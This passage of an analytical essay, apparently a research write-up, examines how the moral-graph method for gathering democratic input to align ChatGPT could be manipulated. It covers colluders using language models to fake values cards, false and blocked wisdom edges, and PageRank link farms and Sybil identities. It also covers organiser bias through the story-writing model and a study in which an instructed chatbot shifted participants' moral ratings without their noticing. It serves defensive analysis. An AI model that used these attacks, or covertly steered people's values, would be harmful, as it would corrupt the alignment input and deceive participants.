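Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that the winning values are less ideological than the messages people start with. Their example is the participant who called abortion murder and ended up with the card "Religious Adherence". Under the winning value in that branch of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT would consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of conscience. They add that 89% of participants whose value lost endorsed the wiser value over their own. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes the 89% as participants who found their own value's position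 fair, which they could do without agreeing with the winner.

The researchers claim robustness only against well-meaning people who repeat a slogan about an issue they haven't thought through. They planned later work on malicious actors, but it does not seem to have appeared. *Full-Stack Alignment* still describes these values as robust to distortion, but it lists as an open question what formal guarantees democratic methods of combining values can offer.

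OpenAI funded the trial, and its call for proposals, *Democratic inputs to AI*, named manipulation by special interest groups among the things that can undermine a democratic process. The follow-up, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), summarises lessons from the ten funded teams and reports no test of such manipulation. It also says that many teams found public opinion changed often, even from day to day. Such changes would make an attack harder to detect, because an organiser who repeated the process and got a different graph couldn't assume that somebody had interfered.

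### Are values cards hard to fabricate?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are somewhat difficult to fabricate because people have to live by a value to learn what to pay attention to. A rousing speech may persuade someone to repeat a slogan, but it won't give them the experience they need to answer the chatbot's questions about it. The trial report similarly predicts that a marketing campaign would fail because the chatbot keeps asking what people care about underneath the slogan.

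The argument holds when a campaign gives its followers only a slogan. If a thousand people type the same slogan, their interviews may still lead to many different cards. A coalition that wants a particular card has to give its members a script with personal stories and a list of things to attend to.

Language models can easily write such scripts. In the trial, GPT-4 wrote the first-person stories that participants voted on. In one, an invented narrator gives up strict routines after a conversation about astronomy, which is the kind of personal detail the interviewer asks for. A colluder could ask a model for a similar account, adapt it for each member and paste the answers into the interview. Models have improved considerably since GPT-4, and an interviewer that only reads text cannot check whether the events happened.

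In its trial report, the institute considers letting a superintelligent AI add edges that humans would then check. It says this would be safe only if moral reasoning is hard to counterfeit, meaning that the AI can't make an arbitrary change of values sound good. The same condition matters when a human attacker uses a model to argue for a false edge.

Colluders could still manipulate the edges even if the interview tested sincerity perfectly. Participants don't have to justify their answers to the stories, and a colluder who honestly describes one value can vote dishonestly about others. Since the edges determine the ranking, they matter more to an attacker than the part of the process the interview protects.

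### The organiser and the story-writing model

The organiser has more control than any coalition of voters, because it chooses the model and writes the prompts that determine what people vote on. With 85 values, 7,140 edges from one value to another are possible, even before counting contexts. The trial produced 100 edges, and participants never saw most of the other possible comparisons.

An organiser could favour a value through the stories the model writes, without adding or changing a vote. The favoured value stays a sink, with no outgoing edges, if the model never writes a story in which someone moves beyond it, and a rival gets no incoming edges if no story has someone moving towards it. The trial report argues that outside auditors can check how interviews became cards and that the graph's legibility makes secret manipulation by AI companies harder. But comparisons the model never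 proposed don't appear in the votes, so auditors would need the exact prompts and a record of every pair the model considered and rejected.

The model can also distort the graph without anyone intending it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites findings by Zhu and colleagues that model-written summaries under-represent minority views and depend on the order of the inputs. A model with similar weaknesses might merge an unusual value into a common one, or overlook it when choosing pairs of values for stories.

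The organiser could also exploit the interview. The design post warns that the chatbot could "lead the witness" and give people false values that serve whoever runs the system. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this concern is realistic. Its 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

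When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and later to 6.8. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

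The sample was a small group of young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this explanation. Their result applies more directly to the interview than to the stories, because participants in the trial read each story once and didn't discuss it with the model.

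Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway voters. In a simple test of this, the model would write two stories for the same pair of values, one for each direction, and the organiser would show them to separate random groups. If both groups mostly saw a gain in wisdom, the stories would be persuading voters more than the values were. Two edges in the trial were dropped over their direction, and the trial report describes them as "bidirectional". This may mean that voters saw stories in both directions for those pairs, but the report gives no such comparison for the edges that entered the graph.

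## How far can a few false edges move the ranking?

Colluders have to win a vote for every edge they add to a moral graph, so the difficulty of an attack depends largely on how many edges it needs. In the example below, a target needs 23 boosters to overtake the leading value, but two well-placed false edges are also enough. The scores are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, not measured from the 2023 graph.

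### Counting score in units

PageRank scores add up to 1, so adding a single card changes all of them. It is easier to start every value with 1 unit. Each value then passes on 85% of its score, split equally among its outgoing edges, and a sink passes on nothing:

$$R(v) = 1 + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{R(u)}{\mathrm{out}(u)}$$

Engström and Silvestrov (2014), in *PageRank for evolving link structures*, use this version and note that its scores are proportional to ordinary PageRank when the walker moves from a sink to a random node. The earlier four-value example also measured scores in units of $b$, the amount that every value receives from restarts and sinks. Dividing the PageRank equation by $b$ gives the equation for $R$, which has only one solution, so $PR(v) = b\,R(v)$ for every value. Spreading the sinks' score equally over all values changes $b$, which multiplies every score by the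 same factor without changing their order. Bressan, Peserico and Pretto (2016), in *The Power of Local Information in PageRank*, use the same fact to leave the spreading step out of their calculations.

A new card lowers $b$ for every value, but it changes an existing value's score in units of $b$ only if a path of edges leads from the new card to that value.

### Boosting the target or capturing the leader

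Suppose the leading value W is a sink with 20 units. Only two values, A and B, have edges to W, and neither has any other outgoing edge. Each has about 11.18 units and passes 85% of them, or 9.5 units, to W, so W has $1 + 9.5 + 9.5 = 20$.

The coalition wants to rank a target T above W. T starts with no incoming edges, so it has 1 unit. A booster with no incoming edges also has 1 unit, and it adds 0.85 to T if its only outgoing edge leads to T. With $k$ boosters, T has $1 + 0.85k$ units, which is 19.7 for 22 boosters and 20.55 for 23, so the coalition needs 23 to put T above W.

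Now suppose voters accept an edge from W to T. Because W was a sink, this is its only outgoing edge and carries the full 85% of its score, or 17 units, which raises T to 18. W still has 20 units, since a value's score depends only on what flows into it. Two boosters would bring T to 19.7, and a third would bring it to 20.55, above W. The coalition therefore needs four accepted edges instead of 23.

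Capturing the outgoing edge of the leader, W, has exactly the same effect as adding 20 boosters, because W has 20 times the score of a booster. A booster contributes only its own base share, while the edge from W redirects support that honest participants built up over many separate judgements.

Como and Fagnani (2013), in *Robustness of large-scale stochastic matrices to localized perturbations*, prove a general limit of this kind. If someone rewrites all the outgoing links of a small set of pages, the total shift in PageRank has an upper bound that depends only on the restart probability and on the set's share of PageRank and of restarts. Low-scoring pages can therefore do little, however their links are arranged. Adalı, Liu and Magdon-Ismail (2011), in *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs*, simulated ten attackers on random graphs of 1,000 nodes and likewise found that attacks were stronger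 when the attacking pages had higher PageRank.

The coalition needs no boosters if it also gets an edge from A to T accepted. A then splits its 9.5 units evenly between W and T. W's score falls to $1 + 4.75 + 9.5 = 15.25$. T receives 4.75 from A and 85% of W's score, for a total of $1 + 4.75 + 12.96 = 18.71$. The second edge therefore both raises T's score and lowers W's.

### When one edge is enough

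A single edge from the leader can also put T first if the leader has a lower score. If the leader has $x$ units and T has no other support, T gets $1 + 0.85x$, which is more than $x$ whenever

$$x < \frac{1}{0.15} \approx 6.67$$

A leader with six supporters that have no support of their own has 6.1 units. One accepted edge gives T 6.19 and first place.

W's score of 20 units is high for a graph of 85 values. Any other value can add at most 0.85 to W's score, so at least 23 values, more than a quarter of the graph, must lie upstream of it. Since the institute picked a winner for each context, many leaders may have had far less support. A leader below 6.67 units has no protection against a single false edge.

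The same arithmetic causes a problem even without an attack. If honest participants discover a value wiser than W and accept the edge from W to it, the new value gets 18 units and W stays on top with 20. PageRank then ranks first a value that voters have judged less wise than another. An organiser could correct this by allowing only sinks to win, but then one false edge from W would disqualify it.

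The result is similar under the other convention for sinks, in which the walker stays put until the next restart. W would have about 133 units as a sink, but a single edge from W to T would reduce W to 20 and put T far ahead with 120.

### Blocking an edge

The coalition can also lower W's rank by blocking one of the edges that support it. If the coalition votes down the edge from A to W, W loses 9.5 units and falls to 10.5. A and B still have 11.18 each, so W drops from first place to third. W ranks below B even though the graph still has an accepted edge marking W as wiser than B.

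Such an attack could easily pass for ordinary disagreement. Klingefjord and colleagues leave a conflict out of the graph if participants cannot resolve it, and they report that this happened about 4% of the time. An auditor who found one more missing edge would have little reason to suspect a coalition.

Blocking an edge puts A and B in the lead, so T still needs 12 boosters to reach 11.2 units and pass them.

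| Attack | False edges accepted | Honest edges blocked | T's score | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters only | 23 | 0 | 20.55 | W, 20 |
| Block the edge from A to W, add boosters | 12 | 1 | 11.2 | A and B, 11.18 |
| Edge from W to T, add boosters | 4 | 0 | 20.55 | W, 20 |
| Edges from W and A to T | 2 | 0 | 18.71 | W, 15.25 |

A coalition that has captured the leader's outgoing edge does better if it doesn't also block the edges that support the leader. If it captures W's outgoing edge and also blocks the edge from A to W, T ends up with only 9.9 units, because T's score now depends on W's, which the block lowers.

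The number of edges also affects how many people the coalition needs. Suppose 15 honest voters oppose each false edge, so an edge needs 16 votes to win a simple majority, and each colluder votes on three stories. The 23 boosters would take 368 votes, which would require at least 123 people, but 16 people could vote in the edges from W and A.

The comparison doesn't account for how hard each edge is to obtain. A story in which someone moves from a mediocre card to T is easier to write and to believe than one in which they move from the leading value to T, and blocking needs no new story. If the aim is only to keep W from winning, blocking is the easiest attack.

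Klingefjord and colleagues also suggest training a model on the ranking of all the values that apply in a context. Pushing W from first place to third would then change the training data for several pairs of values, even if the coalition wasn't trying to promote another value.

### Chains and stars of boosters

Boosters are most effective when each of them has its own direct edge to T. Graph theorists call this shape a star. If the boosters form a chain instead, with each pointing to the next and only the last pointing to T, their contributions shrink with distance. The nearest adds 0.85, the next $0.85^2$, and so on, so that a chain of $k$ boosters gives T

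$$1 + 0.85 + 0.85^2 + \dots + 0.85^k = \frac{1 - 0.85^{k+1}}{0.15}$$

This is always less than 6.67. A chain of any length can add no more than 5.67 units to the target, while the star adds 0.85 for every booster.

| Boosters | T at the end of a chain | T at the centre of a star |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.19 | 3.55 |
| 10 | 5.55 | 9.5 |
| 23 | 6.53 | 20.55 |
| 100 | 6.67 | 86 |

*Ranking pages and the topology of the web* (Arratia and Marijuán, 2011) gives a formula for the target's score in any tree where all paths lead to the target. Each page $k$ steps away contributes $0.85^k$, so the score depends only on the number of pages at each distance.

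Links among the boosters only reduce T's gain. By Adalı and colleagues' formulas, 23 boosters that all link to T would give it 18 units if each also linked to the next in a ring, and only 5.55 if each linked to every other. They prove that a plain star, with no links among the boosters, gives T the highest score and best rank the attackers can achieve with their own links. The best attack therefore looks like many unconnected supporters. On a moral graph, T would look like a value that improves on many others, as a deserving winner would.

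An attacker might hide the star by pointing the boosters at an intermediate value M, with a single edge from M to T. With 26 boosters, T would get 20.6 units and pass W, but M would get 23.1 and outrank T. This works only if M stays below 6.67 units or the organiser allows only sinks to win.

The limit on chains also affects honest judgements, so having more direct supporters soon raises a value's score more than having a longer chain behind it. A value at the end of twenty successive improvements scores less than a value with seven direct supporters, which has 6.95 units. PageRank lets wisdom judgements build on one another, as its advocates intend, but with a follow probability of 0.85, a judgement ten steps back adds only about 0.2 units.

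### What forbidding cycles prevents

A web link farm can trap score by sending the walker back to its target. This multiplies the farm's result by $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the chance that a walker leaving the target returns before it restarts. A coalition cannot do this on a graph without cycles, because $\rho$ is zero and the multiplier is 1.

In the example, T needs all 23 boosters because the graph is acyclic. If T could link back to its boosters, as a web farm's target does, the multiplier would be 3.6 and six boosters would bring T to about 22 units. If T could link to itself, the multiplier would be 6.67 and three boosters would be enough.

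Banning cycles does not change the restart gain. It also does not stop a coalition from capturing or blocking edges, since neither attack requires a cycle.

The ban can even help a coalition that wants to bring W down. Suppose that a value P has 5 units and only one outgoing edge, and that honest edges lead from P to A and from A to W. If the coalition gets a false edge from W to P accepted, that edge closes a cycle, and the rule in the 2024 paper removes all three edges. W falls to 10.5, A falls from 11.18 to 6.93, and B takes first place.

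If the organiser left the cycle in place, the same false edge would instead raise W's score from 20 to about 52, because a walker leaving W would return with probability $0.85^3$, or about 0.61. W's supporters would then want the false edge, whereas under the actual rule its opponents do.

Those opponents usually waste votes by closing the cycle. Doing so lowers W to 10.5, the same score W gets if they block the edge from A to W, and the only other effect is to lower A. The coalition would choose the cycle only if honest support for the edge from A to W were too strong to vote down.

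### Why a sparse graph is fragile

The 2023 graph had 100 edges for 85 values, or about 1.2 outgoing edges per value. Some values must be sinks, and if 25 were, the other 60 would average 1.7 outgoing edges each. Most of those 60 would then have only one or two outgoing edges, so a single edge would often carry half or all of a value's outgoing score.

Suppose every value except the sinks has $m$ outgoing edges, and the values supporting W still have 11.18 units each. Each of their edges to W now carries $9.5/m$ units, so W needs $2m$ supporters to reach 20. A booster also has $m$ edges, because the model pairs it with other values besides T, so it adds only $0.85/m$ units.

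| Outgoing edges per value | Supporters of W | W after one blocked edge | Blocked edges that put W below a supporter | Boosters T needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10.5 | 1 | 23 |
| 2 | 4 | 15.25 | 2 | 45 |
| 4 | 8 | 17.63 | 4 | 90 |

When each value has two outgoing edges, W stays in first place after losing any one edge. But the supporter that loses its edge to W then sends all 9.5 units to the other value it points to. If that value is T, blocking the edge lowers W by 4.75 and raises T by the same amount.

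As long as W is a sink, the first edge added from it carries 17 units, however dense the rest of the graph is. T would get less only if voters had also accepted other edges from W. With two outgoing edges from W, T would have 9.5 units, and with four, 5.25.

Adding edges without adding votes also leaves fewer votes for each edge. The trial's average of at most 15 votes per edge would fall to 7.5 with 200 edges and 3.75 with 400. Under a simple majority, putting W below a supporter would take about 15 votes in every row of the table, while capturing W's outgoing edge would take fewer votes with each row. A denser moral graph is safer only if the organiser collects more votes to match. Adalı and colleagues found that attacks weaken in denser graphs, but they simulated links between web pages, which need no votes, so extra links did not make any other link easier to change.

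Rankings with far more votes can also depend on very few of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes on pairs of answers. The platform uses the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. They found that removing 0.003% of the votes, equivalent to one or two out of 50,000, could change which language model came first.

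The method looks for the most damaging votes to remove, so the result describes a worst case, not ordinary noise. Rankings from MT-bench were more robust, probably because that benchmark uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts. Bradley–Terry has no equivalent of capturing a leader's edge, so the percentage doesn't directly apply to a moral graph.

The same check would be easy to run on a moral graph. Huang and colleagues need an approximation to find the influential votes because they cannot try every combination. But for a graph with 100 edges, an organiser could remove each edge in turn and recompute the winners, then do the same for all 4,950 pairs. Adding each possible new edge in turn would take about 7,000 more runs. The organiser would then know which winners depend on one or two edges, and could collect more votes on those edges before training a model on the graph.

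## Why can no symmetric rule resist false identities?

A symmetric ranking rule depends only on the shape of the graph. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that if such a rule ever ranks one node above another, then somebody can improve their rank by adding false identities. Link farms exploit particular features of PageRank, such as the base share that every new node receives, but replacing PageRank with another symmetric rule would not prevent this kind of manipulation unless the new rule ranked all nodes equally. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) still cites the theorem without qualification, along with its other half, that some asymmetric rules do resist false identities.

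### The terms of the theorem

A reputation function takes a graph of who trusts whom and gives every node a score. PageRank is one example, with links or wisdom edges representing trust.

A reputation function is symmetric if relabelling the nodes doesn't change their scores. If someone swaps the names of two nodes, A and D, everywhere in a graph, a symmetric rule gives the node now called A the score that D had before. The rule cannot use a node's name, age, owner or content, because none of these is part of the graph's shape.

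In a Sybil strategy, the owner of one node replaces it with several and chooses the edges that leave them, but cannot create edges from other people's nodes. Definitions differ on what happens to the edges that already led to the original node. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, lets the attacker divide the incoming trust among the new nodes as long as the total stays the same. The slides are based on the textbook chapter *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011). *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) is stricter and leaves every incoming edge where it was.

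A rule is rank-Sybil-proof if no such strategy lets one of the attacker's identities catch up with or overtake a node that ranked above the attacker. The theorem has to exclude trivial rules, which give all nodes the same score in every graph. These rules are symmetric and nobody can manipulate them, but as Tang notes, they are useless.

"Symmetric" has a second meaning in this literature. Tang calls a system symmetric if everyone sees the same score for a given node, and asymmetric if each viewer has their own scores. PageRank is symmetric in both senses. A version whose walker always restarts at one trusted seed would be symmetric only in Tang's sense. Everyone would see the same scores, but swapping the seed with another node would change them. An organiser can therefore use a system the theorem doesn't cover and still publish a single ranking for everybody, as a moral graph requires.

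### Copying the whole graph

If a symmetric rule is not trivial, it ranks some node $w$ above another node $v$ in at least one graph. The owner of $v$ creates one false identity for every node in that graph and links the false identities in the same pattern as the originals. No edge runs between the copy and the original.

The enlarged graph has two identical halves. Swapping every node with its copy changes only the labels, so a symmetric rule must give $w$ and its copy $w'$ the same score. The owner of $v$ controls $w'$, so they now have an identity tied with $w$, which used to rank above $v$. The tie remains even if the rule lowers every score in the enlarged graph or reorders the nodes completely.

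The earlier four-value example had edges from A to C, from B to C and from C to D, and PageRank put D first with 3.295 units. If the four nodes are web pages, the owner of A, which is in last place with 1 unit, can add copies A′, B′, C′ and D′ with three matching edges. D′ then ties D for first place with 3.295 units.

The attacker can gain more from a tie by making more copies. If the organiser breaks ties at random, nine copies reduce the original leader's chance of winning to 10%. Under many rules, the attacker can also break the tie easily. Under PageRank, for example, one extra booster with an edge to D′ raises D′ to 4.145 units.

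An attacker who knows that the rule is PageRank would usually build a link farm instead, but the copy works without any knowledge of the rule. Tang describes how Google kept its ranking methods secret to stop site owners from gaming them, and how this encouraged research into rules that could safely be public. Keeping a symmetric rule secret does not protect it against the copy, because the attacker needs to see only the graph, and the 2023 moral graph is public.

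### When one false identity is enough

Copying a large graph takes many identities, but limiting how many each person can create would not make a symmetric rule rank-Sybil-proof. Loiseau gives a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if attackers may add only one extra node.

This version follows from the first. After the copying attack, the attacker owns $v$ and all the copied nodes. Merging them into a single node gives back the original graph, with the merged node in the place of $v$, below $w$. We can then undo the merger by taking nodes out of the merged node one at a time, leaving $w'$ until last. The merged node starts below $w$ and ends as $w'$, which ties with $w$, so at some step it must move from below $w$ to level with it or above. That step splits one node into two, which takes one extra identity.

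The last step in the four-value example is decisive. Just before it, the merged node has two supporters, A′ and B′, and a score of 2.7 units, behind D's 3.295. The node then splits into C′, which keeps both supporters, and D′, which receives an edge from C′. D′ scores 3.295 units, tying with D. On a moral graph, the split would divide one value into a lesser and a wiser version of itself.

By the stronger theorem, every non-trivial symmetric rule has some graph in which one false identity is enough. In other graphs the attacker may need many more. The argument also relies on the attacker being free to divide incoming trust, since the merged node's supporters must end up on the right half. The full copying attack does not need that freedom, so it also works under Tang's stricter definition.

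Hopcroft and Sheldon accept that the theorem covers their own proposal, but they call its standard of resistance very strong, because a rule fails it if even one node can gain one place. They aim instead to limit how much an attacker can gain. An organiser will find the size of that gain more useful to know, because the theorem does not distinguish a rule that one person can defeat in an afternoon from one that takes thousands of false identities to defeat.

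### Gaining rank and gaining score

Loiseau distinguishes rank-Sybil-proof rules from value-Sybil-proof ones, under which no identity can get a higher score than the attacker originally had. The theorem concerns rank-Sybil-proofness. A symmetric rule can easily be value-Sybil-proof, but this gives almost no protection.

To see why, take PageRank scores in units of the base share, where every node has at least 1 unit. On a graph of $N$ nodes, no score exceeds $N/0.15$, which is less than $7N$. Now divide every score by $7^N N!$, a number that grows very quickly with each new node. An attacker starts with at least $1/(7^N N!)$. After adding $k$ identities, the attacker's best score is less than

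$$\frac{7(N+k)}{7^{N+k}(N+k)!} = \frac{1}{7^{N+k-1}(N+k-1)!} \le \frac{1}{7^N N!}$$

Nobody can raise their score under this rule by adding identities. But dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order, so a link farm still puts its target first. A moral graph's organiser uses the scores only to choose and order values, and so needs a rule that protects the ranking.

### Trust in strangers

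Later work on file-sharing networks produced related impossibility results and some ways around them. Participants in these networks do work for one another, such as sending files, and each decides whom to serve. An accounting mechanism uses reports of who has worked for whom, which nobody can verify, to give participant $i$ a score for every other participant. Participant $i$ then serves those with high scores.

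False identities are especially useful in a file-sharing network because each one with a good score can receive work of its own. On the web, a booster matters only for the score it passes to the target.

*On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) proves its impossibility result by swapping labels instead of copying a graph. Suppose $i$ trusts $j$, who has worked for $i$. A newcomer $k$ then works for $j$, $j$ reports it, and $i$ gives $k$ a better score. But $j$ could also invent an identity $s$ and report that $s$ did the same work. Before the report, $i$ knows nothing about $k$ or $s$. A mechanism that treats strangers alike must give $s$ the same score it would have given $k$, so $s$ receives work without having done any.

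The argument also assumes that participants without connections do not affect other people's scores, that a single good report from a trusted participant can help a stranger, and that nobody can gain by misreporting their own work. Symmetry here means that $i$ treats other participants the same way regardless of their names, although different participants may give the same person different scores.

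Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found a gap in the proof. Seuken and Parkes had classed the attack as strongly beneficial, meaning that it either requires no work or yields a return on the work invested that grows without limit. But $j$ had to work for $i$ before $i$ would believe any report, and Seuken and Parkes did not count this work. Once it is counted, the return in the proof is finite and the attack is at most weakly beneficial. Stannat and colleagues report that Seuken and Parkes agreed in correspondence.

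The impossibility holds again if we add one more condition, which Stannat and colleagues call parallel-report responsiveness. A rule meets this condition if inventing another identity next to $s$ does not lower the score of $s$. The attacker can then do a fixed amount of honest work, invent any number of identities and collect work through each of them.

Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, had already reached a similar result with the initial work included. Under what they call strong transitive trust, a trusted participant can vouch for any number of newcomers, and the attacker's return has no limit. Under the weak form, the participant is guaranteed to be able to vouch for only one. They designed a weak mechanism that limits the attacker's return by having $i$ reduce its trust in $j$ after serving someone $j$ recommended, until $j$'s credit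 runs out. But they proved that every mechanism with weak transitive trust allows weakly beneficial attacks if it treats strangers alike, ignores unconnected participants and gives nobody a reason to misreport.

Stannat and colleagues also list conditions that are sufficient to keep the return finite. The most important is that all the identities attached to one sponsor must together score no more than a single identity would. As they acknowledge, this hurts honest newcomers who share a sponsor, because the rule cannot distinguish them from false identities.

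A finite return is weak protection for a moral graph, because a coalition that wants one value to win needs to succeed only once, whereas someone who wants unlimited free work has to keep attacking. Stannat and colleagues concede that their standard may look loose. They point out that a version of PageRank meets it automatically when they measure the return in score, because its scores cannot exceed 1. Yet one false identity in that version can bring the attacker unlimited work.

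### Does the theorem apply to moral graphs?

The step that ranks the values is symmetric. PageRank receives a set of nodes and accepted edges, and its scores don't depend on what is written on the cards. If a coalition could add a copied region to the graph, PageRank would have to give the copy of the leading value the same score as the original.

The copy would have to reproduce only the shape of the graph, so the coalition would write its own text on the cards and put its preferred value in the leader's position in the copy. On the web, by contrast, the proof counts the attack as a success if any of the attacker's identities reaches the top, whatever its content.

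If accounts are free, the coalition can create such a region by voting. Copying the 2023 graph with the same number of votes per edge would take 500 false accounts and, at 15 minutes each, about 125 hours of interviews. A program could do the interviews in parallel.

The language model makes an exact copy hard to achieve, even with free accounts. The theorem assumes that attackers choose the edges between their own nodes, but on a moral graph the model selects which pairs of values to turn into stories. For an exact copy, the model would have to propose all 100 edges the coalition wants and label each with the context of the edge it copies. The coalition could vote down extra edges but could not add missing ones. An approximate copy might still do well under PageRank, though the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

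If the organiser verifies accounts, copying the region takes 500 real people, who would make up half of all participants. A tie between two groups of 500 is hard to call manipulation. It counts as a failure in the theorem only because of the assumption that one person controls the whole copied region.

This defence depends on edges reflecting how many people support them, but the edges of a moral graph do so only roughly, because an accepted edge has the same weight whether 5 people voted for it or 50. Suppose five votes are enough when nobody objects, and only the coalition sees the stories in its own region. The second assumption is plausible because the system shows people the stories closest to their cards. The coalition then needs 500 votes for its 100 edges, which takes 167 people voting on three stories each. A quarter of the participants could build a region that ties with the one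 built by everyone else.

Verification also doesn't stop real people from voting dishonestly. Loiseau lists a companion theorem that involves no false identities. If a rule is symmetric and an extra incoming edge never lowers a node's rank, the rule cannot stop every participant from improving their own rank by misreporting whom they trust. On a moral graph, the equivalent is voting down the edges that lead away from one's own value.

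### Deduplication breaks the symmetry

The whole procedure, from interview to winner, is not symmetric, because the steps before the ranking depend on what the cards say. Swapping the texts of two cards could change which cards merge, which pairs of values the model puts into stories and who sees those stories. The theorem therefore applies to the ranking at the end but not to the whole procedure.

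This does not make the procedure safe. The theorem shows that every useful symmetric rule is vulnerable, but not which asymmetric rules are. Asymmetry helps only if it separates honest contributions from false ones. For example, an organiser could make PageRank asymmetric by breaking ties alphabetically, but an attacker would then choose a title that starts with A.

Deduplication does this to a limited extent. If the coalition copied the text of existing cards as well as the shape of the graph, the system would merge the copies with the originals and the attack would achieve nothing. The coalition therefore has to invent 85 values that differ from one another and from the existing ones, and that form plausible chains of improvement. This is hard only without a language model. Cards that differ just enough to avoid merging are a separate problem.

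### Should a ranking of values be Sybil-proof?

The theorem's standard may also be wrong for moral graphs. When one owner creates extra web pages or file-sharing identities, they add no new information, so it is reasonable to require that they never help the owner. But new cards and edges on a moral graph may come from people who have thought of something better. If honest participants articulate a new value and others agree that it is wiser than the current leader, that value should rise in the ranking.

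An honest group and an attacker can add exactly the same nodes and edges. The right response depends on whether many people or one person made the additions, which the graph's shape does not show. A ranking that ignored all such additions would be Sybil-proof, but new participants could never influence it.

The argument of Seuken and Parkes applies here almost unchanged, with accounts in place of file-sharers. Suppose an edge would enter the graph if ten more honest people voted for it. If one person opens ten accounts and casts the same votes, a procedure that treats all accounts alike must also accept the edge. This argument applies to any vote in which additional voters can change the result, and it does not depend on a copied graph or on assumptions about PageRank.

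### Equal treatment of people and of values

In social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, a rule is anonymous if it does not matter who cast which vote, and neutral if it treats all options alike. Both are democratic ideals, and they suit a method that chooses neither experts nor correct values in advance. But this equal treatment also makes a rule vulnerable to false identities.

For participants, the conflict is mostly between treating accounts equally and treating people equally, because one person can create several accounts. Democracies keep a register of voters and count every registered person's vote equally. Similarly, an organiser who verifies participants excludes false accounts before the vote and can then treat everyone alike.

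The drawback is that someone has to keep the register. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites Douceur, who showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks under realistic conditions. It also cites Friedman and Resnick, who found that when people can easily get new names, communities have to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones, unless each person can get only one name that they cannot replace. In the 2023 trial, the survey platform Prolific served as the central authority. A moral graph open to the whole world would need another way to vouch for identities.

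The conflict is harder to resolve for values, because there is no register of genuine ones. An organiser could avoid the theorem by starting the walker at trusted seeds, but would have to decide in advance which values deserve trust. Participants who reject those values could reasonably object that the organiser had made that decision for them. Using a language model to judge from the text which cards count as distinct involves a similar choice, though a less visible one.

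A rule can stay neutral between values if it uses more information than the accepted edges. The organiser records which verified person cast each vote. A ranking could use that record to give each person the same fixed total influence, divided among the edges they support, and give cards no base share. Adding cards would then create no new influence, and 167 people could no longer match 500 by spreading their votes thinly. The theorem would not cover such a rule, because the rule would not depend on the graph's shape alone. Its protection would depend entirely on how well the organiser checked who was voting.

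## Would trusted starting values limit an attack, and who would choose them?

An organiser can make boosters useless by restarting the PageRank walker at a few trusted seeds (nodes chosen in advance as reliable) instead of at a random node. But a coalition can still capture or block edges on a moral graph, and whoever picks the seeds decides which parts of the graph can win.

### Restarting at a seed

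In personalised PageRank, the walker always restarts at the same node $s$. With follow probability $a$, the score of node $v$ is

$$PR_s(v) = (1-a)\sum_{i \ge 0} a^i P_i(v)$$

where $P_i(v)$ is the chance that a walker who starts at $s$ and never restarts is at $v$ after $i$ steps. If no path leads from the seed to $v$, every term is zero. A coalition can point a thousand boosters at its target, and neither they nor the target will score anything until some node within the seed's reach has an edge into the farm.

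In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina used such restarts against groups of file-sharers who vouched for one another to spread fake files. Participants rate each other on past downloads, and the walker follows the ratings but keeps returning to a few "pre-trusted" participants. In simulations, this sharply reduced downloads of fake files even when up to 70% of the network was malicious. The method works less well if a pre-trusted participant belongs to the malicious group, so Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few of them, perhaps the network's designers. The paper leaves how best to choose them to later research.

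*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) applied the idea to the web. An algorithm proposes pages to check, a human expert decides which are honest, and the walker restarts only at those. Fewer than 200 approved sites were enough to filter spam out of a significant part of an index of 31 million. The method relies on good pages seldom linking to bad ones. Spammers can get such links by posting them on open message boards, or by building "honey pots", which are useful pages that attract links from honest people but contain hidden links to spam. Trust therefore has to weaken with distance from the approved pages. In a seven-page example, both pages within two links of the approved pages are good, but one of the three within three links is spam.

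### The price of a high score

*Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018, heavily revised by 2023) analyzes how much protection seeds give by treating the ranker and the spammer as players in a game. It uses the model of a web spammer described earlier, but adds the rule that the spammer cannot buy a trusted page at any price. The ranker chooses the ranking rule and can also watch particular pages closely, which makes them more expensive to take over unnoticed. The spammer knows the rule and the prices, but the ranker doesn't know what the spammer has bought.

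The prices of all untrusted pages add up to 1. Suppose the spammer buys a set of pages $B$ and creates a set $N$. A rule is $\sigma$-spam-resistant if the ranker can set prices so that, whatever the spammer does,

$$\frac{\text{price of } B}{\text{total score of } B \text{ and } N} \ge \sigma$$

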